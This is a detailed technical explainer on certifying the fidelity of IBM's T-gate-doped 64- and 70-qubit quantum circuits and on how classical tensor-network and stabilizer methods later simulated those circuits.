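Both are plausible because S gates, like T gates, are phase shifts applied in software, and the researchers interleaved the runs of the two circuits. They neglect the only remaining effect, a phase shift's slight influence on the next pulse's noise.

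Compared with cross-entropy benchmarking (XEB), the inequality is much less demanding about the noise itself, but it adds requirements about T gates and the second circuit:

| | Fidelity lower bound | XEB as an estimate of fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the noise | any | must be weak |
| Spread over the circuit | may be uneven | must be even |
| Correlated errors | allowed by the inequality | must be absent |
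| Noise on the T gates | must be negligible | allowed |
| Reference circuit with the same noise | needed | not needed |
| Porter–Thomas output probabilities | not needed | needed |
| Simulation of the hard circuit | not needed | needed |

The inequality holds no matter how the errors are correlated, because it only adds up the probabilities of fault paths. But the figure of 0.010 for harmless faults comes from particular noise models, and a different pattern of correlations could change it.

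The two methods also use different data. XEB scores the strings that the hard circuit produced, while the only measurement of that circuit used to calculate 0.349 is its acceptance rate. IBM presents the new method as filling a gap left by earlier experiments, which lacked "a direct certification of the classically hard computation itself". The new certificate is better founded than an extrapolation from smaller circuits, but it is still an inference from an easier circuit.

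### Noise that would defeat the argument

Martiel and colleagues describe two kinds of noise for which the calculated minimum would be wrong. One consists purely of Z errors on the T gates. A T gate is allowed exactly where a Z error passes every check, so no check could detect this noise. The reference circuit would have its usual fidelity and the two circuits' acceptance rates would match, but the doped circuit's fidelity would be below the calculated minimum.

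A Z error in only 0.22% of T gates would halve the fidelity, since 0.9978³¹⁴ is about 0.5. That rate is close to the error rate of the machine's CZ gates, but it would be very high for software rotations. Even McKay and colleagues' limit of 6 × 10⁻⁵ on the systematic error would add up to only about 2% over 314 gates.

The other kind is noise concentrated on harmless faults. In the extreme case, errors occur in every run but always combine into one of the reference circuit's stabilizers. The reference circuit would then have a fidelity of 1, and the T gates could turn all these faults into harmful ones. The inequality would still hold, because p_H would also be 1 and the guaranteed minimum would be 0, but 0.010 would be the wrong value to use for p_H.

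The researchers reply that neither case seems physically realistic. They argue that noise could follow the stabilizers only if it were correlated with the circuit's global properties, and not just with its gates and their arrangement. They add that either kind of noise would have shown up in their experiments with few or moderately many T gates. A stronger test for Z errors is to put S gates at all 314 locations. S gates use the same software mechanism as T gates, and they leave a Clifford circuit whose fidelity can be measured.

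The reply about global properties does not cover every kind of correlated noise, because some harmless faults are local. Suppose that an X error after a CZ gate is always followed by another X error after the next √X gate. Wherever the coin toss left out the S gate, X passes through √X unchanged and the two errors cancel. If there is a T gate between them, the errors instead reverse the direction of its rotation, which typically halves the overlap with the intended state. Such noise does not depend on the rest of the circuit, so the share of harmless faults would not shrink as the circuit grew, contrary to the prediction.

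This is a small worry in practice. Errors that regularly undo themselves one gate later would be strange, and only about 7% of the places after a CZ have a T gate. The test with S gates would also expose such errors, because reversing an S gate is the same as adding a Z error.

Other researchers later checked the strings from the hard circuit itself. Qiu and colleagues report a linear XEB score of 0.390(34) for the 1,389 strings of the revised circuit, using exact probabilities that K. Renaud computed. For the first circuit, Manabe and colleagues obtained 0.350 with a logarithmic version of the score, against a minimum of 0.284. Neither score is a fidelity, and both are less sensitive to errors near the end of the circuit, where most of the T gates are. But if Z errors or converted harmless faults had destroyed most of the hard circuit's fidelity, the scores would probably have been much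 lower.

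## Testing the minimum on circuits that can still be measured

When Martiel and colleagues ran the revised circuit, nobody could yet score its strings, so they tested the inequality on easier versions. Since the inequality covers any number of T gates and any Z rotation, it should also hold for five T gates, and for S gates or Z gates (half-turns about the Z axis) in place of the T gates. In several of these cases the fidelity can still be measured, so they could compare it with the calculated minimum.

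They did this in two experiments, both on the revised circuit. In the main experiment, they measured one version with S gates at all 314 doping sites and another with Z gates there, each with 80 stabilizers and 20 million runs, as they had for the reference circuit. In the second experiment, they also put either T or S gates at 5 and 75 randomly chosen sites. They interleaved all the versions in each experiment.

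The table gives the results, with the standard error of the last digit in brackets.

| Experiment | Gates inserted | Method | Result | Corrected for readout errors | Runs kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | none | DFE | 0.38(1) | 0.55(2) | 0.0383(7) |
| Main | 314 S | DFE | 0.38(1) | 0.55(2) | 0.0379(6) |
| Main | 314 Z | DFE | 0.38(1) | 0.54(2) | 0.0377(6) |
| Main | 314 T | calculated minimum | 0.349 | – | 0.040(1) |
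| Second | none | DFE | 0.38(2) | 0.59(3) | 0.040(1) |
| Second | 5 T | DFE | 0.42(2) | 0.64(3) | 0.0405(5) |
| Second | 5 S | DFE | 0.39(2) | 0.61(3) | 0.041(1) |
| Second | 75 T | XEB | 0.38(4) | 0.51(5) | 0.040(1) |
| Second | 75 S | DFE | 0.42(2) | 0.65(3) | 0.040(1) |
| Second | 314 S | DFE | 0.40(2) | 0.61(3) | 0.042(1) |
| Second | 314 T | calculated minimum | 0.335 | – | 0.042(1) |

Every measured value is above the minimum for its experiment. The second experiment has the lower minimum because the researchers used only 40 stabilizers and 5 million runs for its reference circuit, which made the fidelity less certain. Its results also vary more, but Martiel and colleagues report that the differences between them are all compatible with zero at 95% confidence.

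None of these measurements is precise enough to confirm the predicted loss of at most about 0.01. To stand out from the statistical noise, a drop would have to be about 0.03 in the main experiment and about 0.06 in the second. The tests could therefore reveal a serious failure of the argument, but not a small one.

### S gates and Z gates at all 314 sites

S gates leave the circuit Clifford, so the researchers could measure this version by DFE as easily as the reference circuit.

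This version tests the assumption that harmless faults are rare. A harmless fault that reverses a T gate's rotation typically halves the overlap with the intended state. Reversing an S gate instead leaves the qubit off by a half-turn, and the overlap is typically zero, so S gates are a harsher test than T gates in the same places. If 10% of the kept runs had contained harmless faults, instead of the 1% in the simulations, and most of these faults had passed through an S gate, the fidelity would have fallen from 0.38 to about 0.28. The measured fidelity did not change.

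S gates can also turn harmful faults into harmless ones, which could in principle hide such a loss. The two effects would cancel only if the noise favoured the harmless faults of both circuits equally, and it is hard to see why it would.

The S gates also test for Z errors in the software rotations, which no check can detect. If such errors had affected about 0.024% of the S gates, the fidelity would have fallen by roughly 0.03, just enough to notice. That rate is close to the error rate of an ordinary microwave pulse and about a ninth of the rate that would halve the fidelity. The test therefore rules out a large loss of fidelity from these errors, provided T gates are no noisier than S gates.

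The Z gates are a weaker test because they reverse the signs of some stabilizers but leave the strings unchanged, so the researchers measured the same 80 stabilizers as for the reference circuit. An error that reverses a half-turn leaves the qubit off by a full turn, which has no effect, so adding Z gates doesn't make a harmless fault harmful. The agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable and that half-turns in software add little noise.

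An error that occurred only with eighth-turns would not show up in either version, so the researchers had to measure circuits with T gates to look for one.

### Five T gates, measured directly

DFE also works for non-stabilizer states. When a T gate splits a stabilizer into two Pauli strings, each has an ideal average of 1/√2, or about 0.71, instead of 1. The researchers choose strings at random, with probabilities proportional to the squares of their ideal averages. They measure each chosen string and divide the result by that string's ideal average. The mean of these ratios is the fidelity.

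Dividing by a small number magnifies the statistical error. A string with an ideal average of *a* needs 1/*a*² times as many runs as a stabilizer for the same precision. A T gate splits only the strings that have an X or a Y at its location, about half of them, so each added T gate multiplies the average number of runs by about 1.5. For five T gates the factor is 1.5⁵, or 7.6. The researchers used 35.1 million runs for the five T gates, about seven times the 5 million they used for the five S gates. For 75 T gates the factor would be about 1.6 × 10¹³, so a measurement that took 24 minutes with S gates would take about 700 million years.

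Choosing the strings also becomes too hard for a classical computer. The researchers' program builds each string one letter at a time. At each of the 64 qubits, it calculates how likely I, X, Y and Z are, given the letters already chosen. For each calculation, it simulates a circuit that contains two copies of the doped circuit and two copies of its inverse, so it has up to four times as many T gates. If the doped circuit has five T gates, the program has to simulate up to 20, which is manageable. With 75, it would have to simulate up to 300, but QuiZX, the simulator the researchers used, can handle about 80.

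The measured fidelity was 0.42(2) with five T gates and 0.38(2) for the reference circuit. This is good evidence that the software applies the right rotation. If the machine had left out the T gates, each omission would typically have reduced the fidelity by about 15%, and all five together by more than half. Five gates are too few to test for noise, however. Their failure rate would have to reach about 3% before the loss was noticeable, and few harmless faults pass through only five locations.

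### Seventy-five T gates, scored by simulation

At 75 T gates, the researchers switched to cross-entropy benchmarking (XEB). XEB can't measure how well a machine runs the reference circuit, because all of that circuit's output strings are equally likely, so a perfect machine and a random number generator both score 0.

With T gates, a perfect machine scores higher. In simulations of smaller circuits, Martiel and colleagues found that its score approaches 1, as for a typical random circuit, when the number of T gates is comparable to the number of qubits. The revised circuit has 64 qubits, so 75 T gates should be enough, and the probabilities of the strings from the experiment fit the Porter–Thomas distribution well. Since QuiZX reaches its limit at about 80 T gates, XEB is both meaningful and possible with this program only for a narrow range of T-gate counts.

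Even within that range, the calculation was slow. The quantum computer produced 1,197 strings in 856 seconds. Calculating the ideal probability of one string took an average of 54,041 seconds, or about 15 hours, on 56 processor threads. The researchers ran many of these jobs in parallel on a cluster. Running them one after another would have taken about two years. In total, the jobs used about a million thread-hours.

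The XEB score was 0.38(4), more than nine standard errors above the 0 expected from random strings. The reference circuit's DFE fidelity was also 0.38, with an uncertainty of 0.02, but the same readout errors lower an XEB score less than a DFE fidelity. Misreading one qubit can turn a +1 into a −1 in DFE, whereas in XEB it replaces the string with another whose probability is unrelated, so that run contributes about 0 on average.

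After correction for readout errors, the score is 0.51(5), against a fidelity of 0.59(3) for the reference circuit. The difference of 0.08 has a standard error of 0.06, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers also scale the score down to the value DFE would have given with the same readout errors. From the figures in the table, this value is about 0.33, slightly below the experiment's minimum of 0.335. The uncertainty is about 0.03, so the result does not contradict the minimum, but it supports it less strongly than the uncorrected score of 0.38 does.

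The test also does not rule out errors specific to T gates. Within their uncertainty, the corrected figures are consistent with T gates reducing the fidelity by up to a third, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.5% per T gate. At that rate, 314 T gates would reduce the fidelity by about four-fifths.

There could be even more errors than this, because XEB is less sensitive to errors near the end of the circuit. According to Qiu and colleagues, 278 of the 314 T gates are in the last ten of the 73 layers, so a random choice of 75 sites would include about 66 from those layers.

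### Comparing the syndromes

The check results are the only evidence the researchers collected about errors in the circuit with all 314 T gates. They compared these results with those from the other versions by the share of runs kept and the frequency of each possible syndrome.

The share of runs kept did not fall as the researchers added gates. It ranged from 0.0377% to 0.040% in the main experiment and from 0.040% to 0.042% in the second. In both experiments, the version with 314 T gates had a slightly higher share than the reference circuit, although noisy T gates should have lowered the share.

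The full syndrome distribution contains more information. It covers all 4,096 possible syndromes of the twelve checks and includes every run, even the more than 99.9% that the researchers discard. An X or Y error at a T gate would change a particular set of check results, making some syndromes more common and others rarer. Martiel and colleagues found excellent agreement between the distributions from all the versions. They take this as strong support for two assumptions behind the minimum, that the inserted gates are noiseless and that the noise is otherwise the same in every version.

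The syndromes support the second assumption, because a general change in the noise between versions would alter them. For the T gates themselves, the syndromes are evidence only against X and Y errors at sites where a check can detect them. The evidence against Z errors comes from the fidelity measured with S gates, so it assumes that T and S gates are equally clean. This is reasonable, since both are phase shifts in software and differ only in size.

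### With all the T gates in place

None of these tests measures fidelity with all 314 T gates in place. The scores that others later calculated for the hard circuits' strings come closest to doing so. For the first circuit, Manabe and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.298 to 0.403, above its minimum of 0.284. For the revised circuit, Qiu and colleagues give a score of 0.390(34). Correcting for the average readout error raises that score to about 0.51, with a standard error of 0.04, which is close to the reference circuit's corrected fidelity of 0.55(2).

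The revised circuit's score sets a much tighter limit on the rate of errors specific to T gates than the test with 75 T gates did. If XEB responded fully to such errors, a rate above about 0.1% per gate would be hard to reconcile with the score. The real limit is looser because so many of the T gates are in the last ten layers. For Z errors near the end of the circuit, the S-gate measurements are still better evidence.

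## How hard the revised circuit is to simulate

In their paper, Martiel and colleagues estimated that current algorithms could not feasibly simulate the revised circuit, but other researchers have since done so. The circuit appeared on the Quantum Advantage Tracker on 11 September 2026, and later that month K. Renaud posted a calculation of the exact probabilities of its 1,389 published strings. In November, Qiu and colleagues used eight GPUs to sample new strings from the circuit, in about the same time as the quantum computer and with higher fidelity.

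This answers the question for one circuit but not for the whole family it belongs to. Hangleiter distinguishes two tests of quantum advantage. One is whether the advantage grows with the size of the problem, to which complexity theory is relevant. The other is whether an experiment beats the best classical attempt in practice, which simulations determine.

### What complexity theory covers

The theory relies on the concepts of #P ("sharp P") and #P-hardness. The class #P consists of counting problems in which each solution is quick to check, such as counting the ways to make a long logical formula true. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in #P.

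The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes of problems, starting with those a computer can solve quickly. The next level contains problems of whether a solution exists, and each higher level adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every". For example, deciding whether there is a move that wins against every reply is one level above deciding whether there is a winning move. If two neighbouring levels were equal, all the levels above would be equal to them too. Researchers call this a collapse, and most think it almost as unlikely as a fast method for solving every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

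Martiel and colleagues first prove that their circuit family is universal, meaning that some choice of angles makes it carry out any quantum computation. They consider alternating layers of CZ gates with H gates between them and a Z rotation of any angle on every qubit in every layer. If all the angles are zero, the layers eventually undo one another. On a ring of n qubits, where n is a power of 2, this happens after 3n repetitions of the two-layer pattern. Switching on a single rotation then leaves a single gate, and its position determines which one:

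- at the very end, a Z rotation
- after the first layer of H gates, an X rotation
- after the second layer of H gates, a rotation that entangles two neighbours

These three kinds of gate are enough to build any quantum circuit. But on 64 qubits, this construction uses 384 CZ layers for each gate, while the whole revised circuit has 73. Universality therefore applies to circuits in the family that are much deeper than this one.

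A universal family includes circuits whose output probabilities are #P-hard to calculate, even to within a few per cent. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in the polynomial hierarchy. If a fast classical program could sample exactly from every circuit in the family, a string's probability would be the share of random-bit sequences that make the program output it. Estimating such a share to within a few per cent is a problem low in the hierarchy, so the #P-hard problem would be too, and the hierarchy would collapse.

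### From the worst case to random circuits

These results would hold even if only a few peculiar circuits were hard, so the researchers extend them to random ones. They start with the angles α of a hard circuit and add a random amount β to each, which gives a circuit with completely random angles. Then they consider the circuits with angles

α + (1 − θ)β.

The circuit is random at θ = 0 and becomes the hard circuit at θ = 1. In between, the probability of any given output string is very nearly a polynomial in θ.

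Two points determine a straight line, and in the same way d + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree d. Someone with a program that worked on random circuits could run it for many values of θ close to 0, where the circuits are still almost random, reconstruct the polynomial and read off its value at θ = 1. With about 6d points, the reconstruction works even if a third of the answers are wrong. Calculating the probabilities exactly for at least eight-ninths of these nearly random circuits is therefore #P-hard. (Strictly, the theorem applies to circuits in which a close polynomial approximation replaces each rotation.)

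The argument has a gap because a useful simulator need not be exact. One whose whole distribution is nearly right may still misestimate a typical string's probability, which averages 2⁻ⁿ, by a sizeable fraction. To rule out such simulators, the researchers would have to show that the probabilities are #P-hard to calculate even with an error of 2⁻ⁿ/poly(n), where poly(n) is some polynomial in n. Their proof tolerates only much smaller errors, because extending a polynomial far beyond its known points magnifies any mistake in them. They therefore have to assume hardness at the larger error, and also that the hierarchy does not collapse. The argument for random circuit sampling has the same gap.

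The theorem also describes different circuits from those in the experiment. It averages over random angles at every location, so a typical circuit has a non-Clifford rotation at nearly every location. The revised circuit has T gates, whose angle is fixed, at only a few of these locations. The theorem also concerns samplers whose output is close to the ideal distribution, and the output of a quantum computer with a fidelity of about 0.38 is not that close. The theory gives good reason to expect the family to become hard to simulate as the circuits grow, but it does not quantify the difficulty at 64 qubits.

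### Tensor networks

Martiel and colleagues examined the leading methods for simulating the circuit they ran and found each one impractical. This is a survey of known methods, so it doesn't prove that the circuit is hard to simulate. They assessed only how hard it would be to calculate the probability of a given string, which is usually easier than sampling.

A tensor network represents a circuit as many small tables of numbers, linked wherever a qubit passes from one gate to the next. To find a string's amplitude, a program merges the tables one after another until a single number is left. The order of merging does not affect the answer, but it determines how large the tables become. An order has width w if the largest table it produces has 2ʷ entries.

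A low width requires ways of dividing the circuit with little entanglement between the parts. The lowest entanglement the researchers found in 100 million random divisions was 27, and they conclude that a program using that division would need at least 2²⁷ operations. That is only about 134 million, which a laptop can perform in about a second. They also quote a number of operations that grows as 2²ʳ for entanglement r, which gives 2⁵⁴ for this division, but a few GPUs could perform that many.

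The search is also weak evidence about the best division. The entanglement across each division is the rank of a 32 × 32 table of 0s and 1s, and the lowest rank among 100 million random tables would typically also be 27. The result shows that the state looks random when divided at random, but a carefully chosen division could still have less entanglement.

The researchers also ran a general-purpose program that searches for good merging orders. The best order it found needed a table with 2⁷¹ entries, 128 times the number of amplitudes in the full 64-qubit state. A simulation could store the full state instead, so that figure reflects the weakness of the search more than the difficulty of the circuit.

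Manabe and colleagues, who had simulated the first circuit, found a better order for a ring. Its width is the number of qubits or the depth, whichever is smaller, so 64 for the revised circuit. Cutting the ring open between two neighbouring qubits avoids such a large table, but the program then has to repeat the calculation for every combination of values on the severed links, about 2³⁶ (69 billion) times. Even if each repetition took only the half-minute that eight GPUs needed for the first circuit, the total would be about 70,000 years. The team concluded that the revised circuit was out of practical reach of the exact tensor-network methods they had considered. Those methods work equally well for any single-qubit gates, so it doesn't help that nearly all the gates in this circuit are Clifford gates.

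### Matrix product states

A matrix product state (MPS) simulation saves memory by approximating the quantum state. The program arranges the qubits in a line. At each division between neighboring qubits, it writes the state as a sum of terms, each combining one state of the left part with one of the right. The number of terms it keeps is the bond dimension. In many circuits, a few terms have most of the weight, so dropping the others introduces little error.

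In a highly entangled stabilizer state, all the terms have the same weight, which physicists call a flat spectrum, so keeping a tenth of them gives a fidelity of at most 0.1. With 32 bits of entanglement there are 2³² terms, and a fidelity of 0.38 would require keeping 1.6 billion of them. The table for a single qubit would then have about 5 × 10¹⁸ entries.

T gates make the spectrum less flat, but Martiel and colleagues found that it still fell off slowly in tests on 14 qubits. They also ran an MPS program for the revised circuit on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the computing time grew by a factor of about 2.6 with each layer. A comparison circuit with arbitrary random gates in place of the Clifford gates was much easier to approximate.

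But high entanglement does not always make sampling hard. In an earlier experiment, IBM's researchers prepared a 70-qubit graph state without T gates and measured each qubit along a non-Clifford axis. They estimated that some classical methods would need up to 10²⁵ seconds. Qiu and colleagues produced as many strings in 21 minutes on eight GPUs, using a method that is exact apart from rounding. Because the two halves of the state were maximally entangled, measuring one half gave 35 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their program generated these bits and then calculated the resulting state of the other 35 qubits, which fits in the memory of two GPUs. This method does not work for the revised circuit, which has T gates inside it, but it shows that an estimate based only on known methods can be far off.

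### Stabilizer decompositions

The computation required by the next group of methods depends on the number of T gates instead of the entanglement. These methods express the effect of the T gates as a sum of stabilizer states, each easy to handle. Treating T gates one by one doubles the number of terms with each gate, but treating them in groups needs fewer terms. One known decomposition covers six T gates with seven terms instead of 64.

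Researchers conjecture that even an approximate simulation of t T gates needs a number of terms that grows at least as fast as 2^(0.228t). For t = 314,

2^(0.228 × 314) = 2^71.6 ≈ 3.6 × 10²¹.

A computer that handled a billion terms a second would take about 110,000 years to get through them.

Existing software does not reach the conjectured limit. The fastest program Martiel and colleagues tested was QuiZX, which they timed on versions of the revised circuit with up to 70 T gates. The time grew as 2^(0.327t), or almost tenfold for every ten additional T gates. At that rate, one string of the full circuit would take about 3 × 10²³ times as long as one string of a version with 75 T gates, which took 15 hours. The growth rate is a better guide here than the fitted curve's absolute times, because the curve, if it is in seconds, gives only about eight minutes for 75 T gates.

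Sampling with these methods usually takes more computation than calculating one probability. The standard procedure chooses the string one bit at a time, and each choice takes as much computation as calculating an amplitude of a circuit with twice as many T gates. *Classical Clifford+T Sampling without Computing Marginals* (2026) presents an exact algorithm that avoids this doubling. The number of amplitudes it needs depends mainly on the number of T gates. The algorithm removes much of the extra computation, but each amplitude would be as hard to calculate as before.

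Hybrid methods track the Clifford gates exactly and use an MPS only for what the T gates add. In the revised circuit, they can assign the first 64 T gates to separate, unentangled qubits, where they add almost no computing time. The other 250 build up entanglement, and in the researchers' test each one multiplied the bond dimension by 2^0.19. At that rate, the bond dimension would reach its maximum of 2³² by about the 230th T gate. Computing time grows as the cube of the bond dimension, so it more than doubles with every two of these T gates.

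### Settling for a noisy imitation

A classical program only has to match the quantum computer's noisy output, and some algorithms take advantage of noise. To reproduce this experiment's fidelity, these algorithms would have to work at an error rate of about 0.039% per gate. The method that Martiel and colleagues tried had previously worked at error rates down to 6%, about 150 times as high. On the revised circuit, it reached its memory limit after four layers.

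A simulation could also replace some T gates with S gates, which are easy to simulate. Each replacement multiplies the fidelity by about 0.85. In tests on slices of the circuit 12 and 14 qubits wide, replacing more than five T gates lowered the fidelity below 0.38. A more efficient method, which treats T gates in groups, might remove 12. That would make the simulation only about seven times as fast, if the conjectured scaling holds.

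### Whether the restricted sites matter

The checks allow few T gates early in the circuit, and the researchers tested whether this made the circuit easier to simulate. They generated 20 small circuits, each with 20 qubits, 20 layers and ten checks, and put 100 T gates in each, first at permitted sites and then anywhere. They calculated each circuit's stabilizer Rényi entropy, a measure of how far the output is from a stabilizer state. The lowest value with restricted sites was 17.66, and the highest with free placement was 18.00. They concluded that the restriction has little effect and that the circuits should still be hard to simulate with stabilizer methods.

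The test could not have shown much of a difference. A completely random state of 20 qubits has a value of about 18, so 100 T gates had already brought the circuits close to the maximum. More importantly, the measure describes only the final state. A T gate near the end of a circuit can move that state as far from a stabilizer state as an early one can, but the late gate may be much easier to simulate.

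### How Renaud and Qiu's group simulated the circuit

Renaud's program takes advantage of both the Clifford gates and the late T gates. It replaces each T gate with an extra qubit. A Clifford gate couples the extra qubit to the data qubit, and the calculation later projects the extra qubit onto a fixed state. Every operation before the projections is Clifford, so until then the 64 data qubits and 314 extra qubits are in one large stabilizer state, which corresponds to a graph with 378 points.

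The amplitude of a string is then a sum over all 2³¹⁴ combinations of values for the extra qubits. The program computes this sum one point of the graph at a time. Its table has 2ʷ entries, where w is now the largest entanglement between the points already processed and the rest. Clifford gates only determine which points are joined, so a well-chosen order can keep w far below 64. Renaud's order gives w = 36, so the table takes up about 550 gigabytes.

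Qiu and colleagues split the calculation into four parts, which reduced the width to 34 and let the table fit on a single GPU. To sample, their program:

1. chooses the first 44 bits of a string at random
2. calculates the amplitudes of all 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to complete it
3. draws the last 20 bits with the resulting probabilities

Apart from rounding, the only approximation is in the first step, which treats all 44-bit beginnings as equally likely. To measure its effect, the researchers selected 64 of the strings in advance and recalculated their amplitudes with higher precision. The average loss of overlap was only 0.02%, from which they derived a fidelity of at least 0.908 at 95% confidence. With 64 test cases, this lower bound could not have exceeded 0.911 even for a perfect program, so the actual fidelity is probably much closer to 1.

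Eight GPUs took 864 seconds to produce 1,389 strings, and the quantum computer took about 870 seconds. The GPU time excludes queueing and planning the calculation, so Qiu and colleagues call the two times equal within the uncertainty. The GPUs' strings also have a higher cross-entropy score than the quantum computer's 0.39. To match 0.39, the GPUs could calculate about 540 strings and fill in the rest at random, which would take less than six minutes.

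### Why late T gates are cheap

Only one of the 314 T gates is in the first 50 layers. Qiu and colleagues show why this matters by dividing the circuit at some layer and deriving a limit on the width:

w ≤ κ + E + 1 + γ.

Here κ is the number of independent T gates before the division, E is the largest entanglement that the Clifford gates have created between two parts of the ring by that point, and γ is the largest number of later two-qubit gates that connect such parts. T gates after the division do not appear in the formula. They add points to the graph, so the calculation takes longer in proportion, but they do not make the tables larger.

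Dividing the circuit after layer 52 gives a limit of 2 + 31 + 1 + 22 = 56. A more detailed calculation lowers the limit to 43, and Renaud's order lowers it further.

Qiu and colleagues then moved some of the T gates to random places in the first half of the circuit, ignoring the checks. With 36 early T gates, the lowest width they found in a short search rose from 39 to 54. With more than about 60, it reached 64, where the method is no better than storing the full state. Six early T gates were enough to exceed what their program can handle. The circuit had 314 T gates in every case, so the total number of T gates is a poor guide to how hard a circuit is to simulate with this method.

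The revised circuit has so few early T gates because the error checks cover the early layers most thoroughly. Qiu and colleagues conclude that, at least in circuits like this one, verifying the circuit and making it hard to simulate place competing demands on the same early sites. They generated random circuits with one check for every four qubits to see how general the conflict is. When depth equaled width, about 6% of the early sites remained available at 64 qubits, enough for almost the maximum number of independent early T gates. When depth was one and a half times the width, no early sites remained in 59 of 60 circuits.

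The conflict is therefore not inevitable. Qiu and colleagues also constructed theoretical examples in which any number of T gates is compatible with the checks and does not reduce fidelity. It is an open question whether a real machine can combine many early T gates with a high certified fidelity.

### The third circuit

IBM's researchers responded within a week of the classical result. On 10 November they posted a third doped circuit, also with 64 qubits, that has many more T gates in its first half. According to Qiu and colleagues, it compares with the revised circuit as follows:

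| | Revised circuit | Third circuit |
|---|---|---|
| T gates in the first half | 1 | 35 |
| Independent T gates in the first half | 1 | 34 |
| Checks | 12 | 7 |
| Minimum fidelity | 0.349 | 0.162 |
| Lowest width found | 36 | 61 |

A table with 2⁶¹ entries would need more than 18 billion gigabytes, so the method that worked on the revised circuit is not feasible for the third. The lower fidelity is consistent with the idea that early T gates reduce error detection, although two circuits are too few to establish a pattern.

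The width of 61 is the smallest that one search found, not a proven minimum, and it applies to one method. Even for the revised circuit, the only proven lower limit on the width is 10, far below the 36 that Renaud achieved.

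## The classical simulation of the first circuit

The first circuit could be simulated with a simpler method than the revised one. Manabe and colleagues used a tensor network that treats all single-qubit gates alike, so the 468 T gates made no difference to the amount of computation. Stabilizer methods would have needed about 10³² terms for that many T gates, according to their conjectured scaling. The tensor network's computation depended only on the arrangement of the qubits in an open row, the CZ gates between neighbours, and the circuit's depth of just 70 layers.

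### Working along the row

Simulations usually follow a circuit through time, layer by layer. For 70 qubits, that can mean keeping track of 2⁷⁰ amplitudes. Manabe and colleagues instead worked along the row of qubits, processing all 70 layers for one qubit before moving on to the next.

This works because a CZ gate passes very little between its two qubits. If the left-hand qubit is 0, the gate does nothing to the right-hand one, and if it is 1, the gate applies a Z. In symbols,

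CZ = |0⟩⟨0| ⊗ I + |1⟩⟨1| ⊗ Z.

Each gate's effect on the right-hand qubit therefore depends on a single bit. Two neighbours share a CZ gate in every second layer, for a total of 35 gates, so 35 bits describe one possible history of the left-hand qubit at those gates. Because the qubit is in a superposition, each history has its own amplitude.

To calculate the amplitude of one output string, the program:

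1. makes a table for qubit 1 with an entry for each of its 2³⁵ histories, giving the amplitude for the qubit to start at 0, go through that history and end at the string's first bit
2. brings in qubit 2, adds up the contributions of all the histories of qubit 1, and is left with a table of the histories of qubit 2 at its gates with qubit 3
3. continues in the same way to qubit 70, which has no neighbour on its right, so that only a single number remains

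That number is the string's amplitude, and its squared size is the probability.

The program moves from one qubit to the next gate by gate, because comparing every history of one qubit with every history of the next would take far too long. It replaces one bit of the history at a time, so the table stays the same size. Some of these steps would briefly double the table, so the program first merges two of the small tables that represent gates, then adds them to the large one.

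The largest table has 2³⁵ entries and takes up 256 gibibytes (about 275 gigabytes). Its size depends on the depth of the circuit, not on the number of qubits. A row of 700 qubits with the same depth would need no more memory and only about ten times as many operations, so lengthening the row would have done little to prevent classical simulation.

Working sideways through a circuit is a standard idea, but the general-purpose search that Martiel and colleagues ran on the first circuit did not find this path. The best path it found needed a table with 2⁴³ entries, 256 times as many as the sideways path, though the two groups may have counted slightly differently. When Manabe and colleagues tried the same search program, it did well on shallow circuits but fell further behind as depth increased. They also used an algorithm called Ratcatcher, which works on networks that can be drawn without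 crossing lines, to prove that every order of merging needs a table at least as large as theirs.

### What the calculation took

Manabe and colleagues ran 32 machines in parallel, spreading the table over the eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs in each. Each machine's first calculation was slower, and every string after that took about 32 seconds. The last machine finished after 37 minutes and 16 seconds, for a total of about 159 GPU-hours. The circuit was only slightly too deep for much cheaper hardware, since the same method handled 70-qubit circuits with up to 60 layers on a consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

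IBM had said in a press release about two weeks earlier that the task would take about 15 minutes on the quantum computer but "infeasible amounts of time" with leading classical methods. It gave no figure for the classical time. The statement fairly described the methods IBM's researchers had tried, but they had not tried the one that suited the circuit's layout.

The 37 minutes cover only checking the quantum computer's strings. Manabe and colleagues separately estimated the time for sampling new ones. Each calculation can leave the last eight bits of the string open and return the amplitudes of all 256 endings, with hardly any extra work. A program could then sample as Qiu and colleagues did for the revised circuit, choosing the first 62 bits at random and calculating only the last eight. This shortcut shifts about 2.5% of the total probability.

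To match a fidelity of 0.284, a classical program could calculate 583 strings properly and fill in the other 1,468 at random. On the same 256 GPUs, this would take an estimated 10.6 minutes, while the quantum computer took 16.1. Using 0.284 favours the classical side because it is the minimum, and the true fidelity may be higher. But even matching a fidelity of 0.40 would take only about 14 minutes.

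Classical computers could therefore now simulate the first circuit with a practical amount of memory and time. Manabe and colleagues did not generate new samples, but they almost certainly could have, because they had already carried out the same calculation 2,051 times.

### Scoring the strings

With the exact probabilities, Manabe and colleagues could score the hard circuit's own output. They used the logarithmic version of cross-entropy benchmarking, log-XEB, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves:

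F = γ + n ln 2 + (mean of ln p over the samples).

Here p is the ideal probability of a string, n is the number of qubits and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Adding n ln 2 has the same effect as multiplying each probability by 2ⁿ.

If the ideal probabilities follow the Porter–Thomas distribution, the mean of ln(2ⁿp) is −γ for strings guessed at random and 1 − γ for strings from a perfect machine. Adding the constant γ makes these scores 0 and 1, as in the linear version.

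The 2,051 strings scored 0.350, with a 95% interval from 0.298 to 0.403. The score is 13 standard errors above that for random guessing. It is compatible with the reference circuit's fidelity of 0.32(1) and with the doped circuit's minimum of 0.284.

Reading the score as a fidelity requires some assumptions:

- The ideal probabilities follow the Porter–Thomas distribution.
- A run with an error returns a string that is no more probable than a random guess.
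- The strings are independent of one another, which the calculation of the interval also requires.

As with linear XEB, the second assumption fails for some errors just before the measurement, so the score can be higher than the fidelity.

Readout errors also make the comparison look better than it is. Correcting for them raises the reference circuit's fidelity from 0.32 to 0.57, which implies that the machine misread each qubit about 0.55% of the time. At that rate, readout errors would reduce a fidelity measured by DFE by 44%, but an XEB score by only 32%. A doped circuit as good as the reference circuit should therefore have scored about 0.39 rather than 0.32. The doped circuit actually scored 0.350, which is a little lower than 0.39, though chance could easily explain the difference. On the DFE scale, its score is roughly 0.29, with an uncertainty of at least 0.02.

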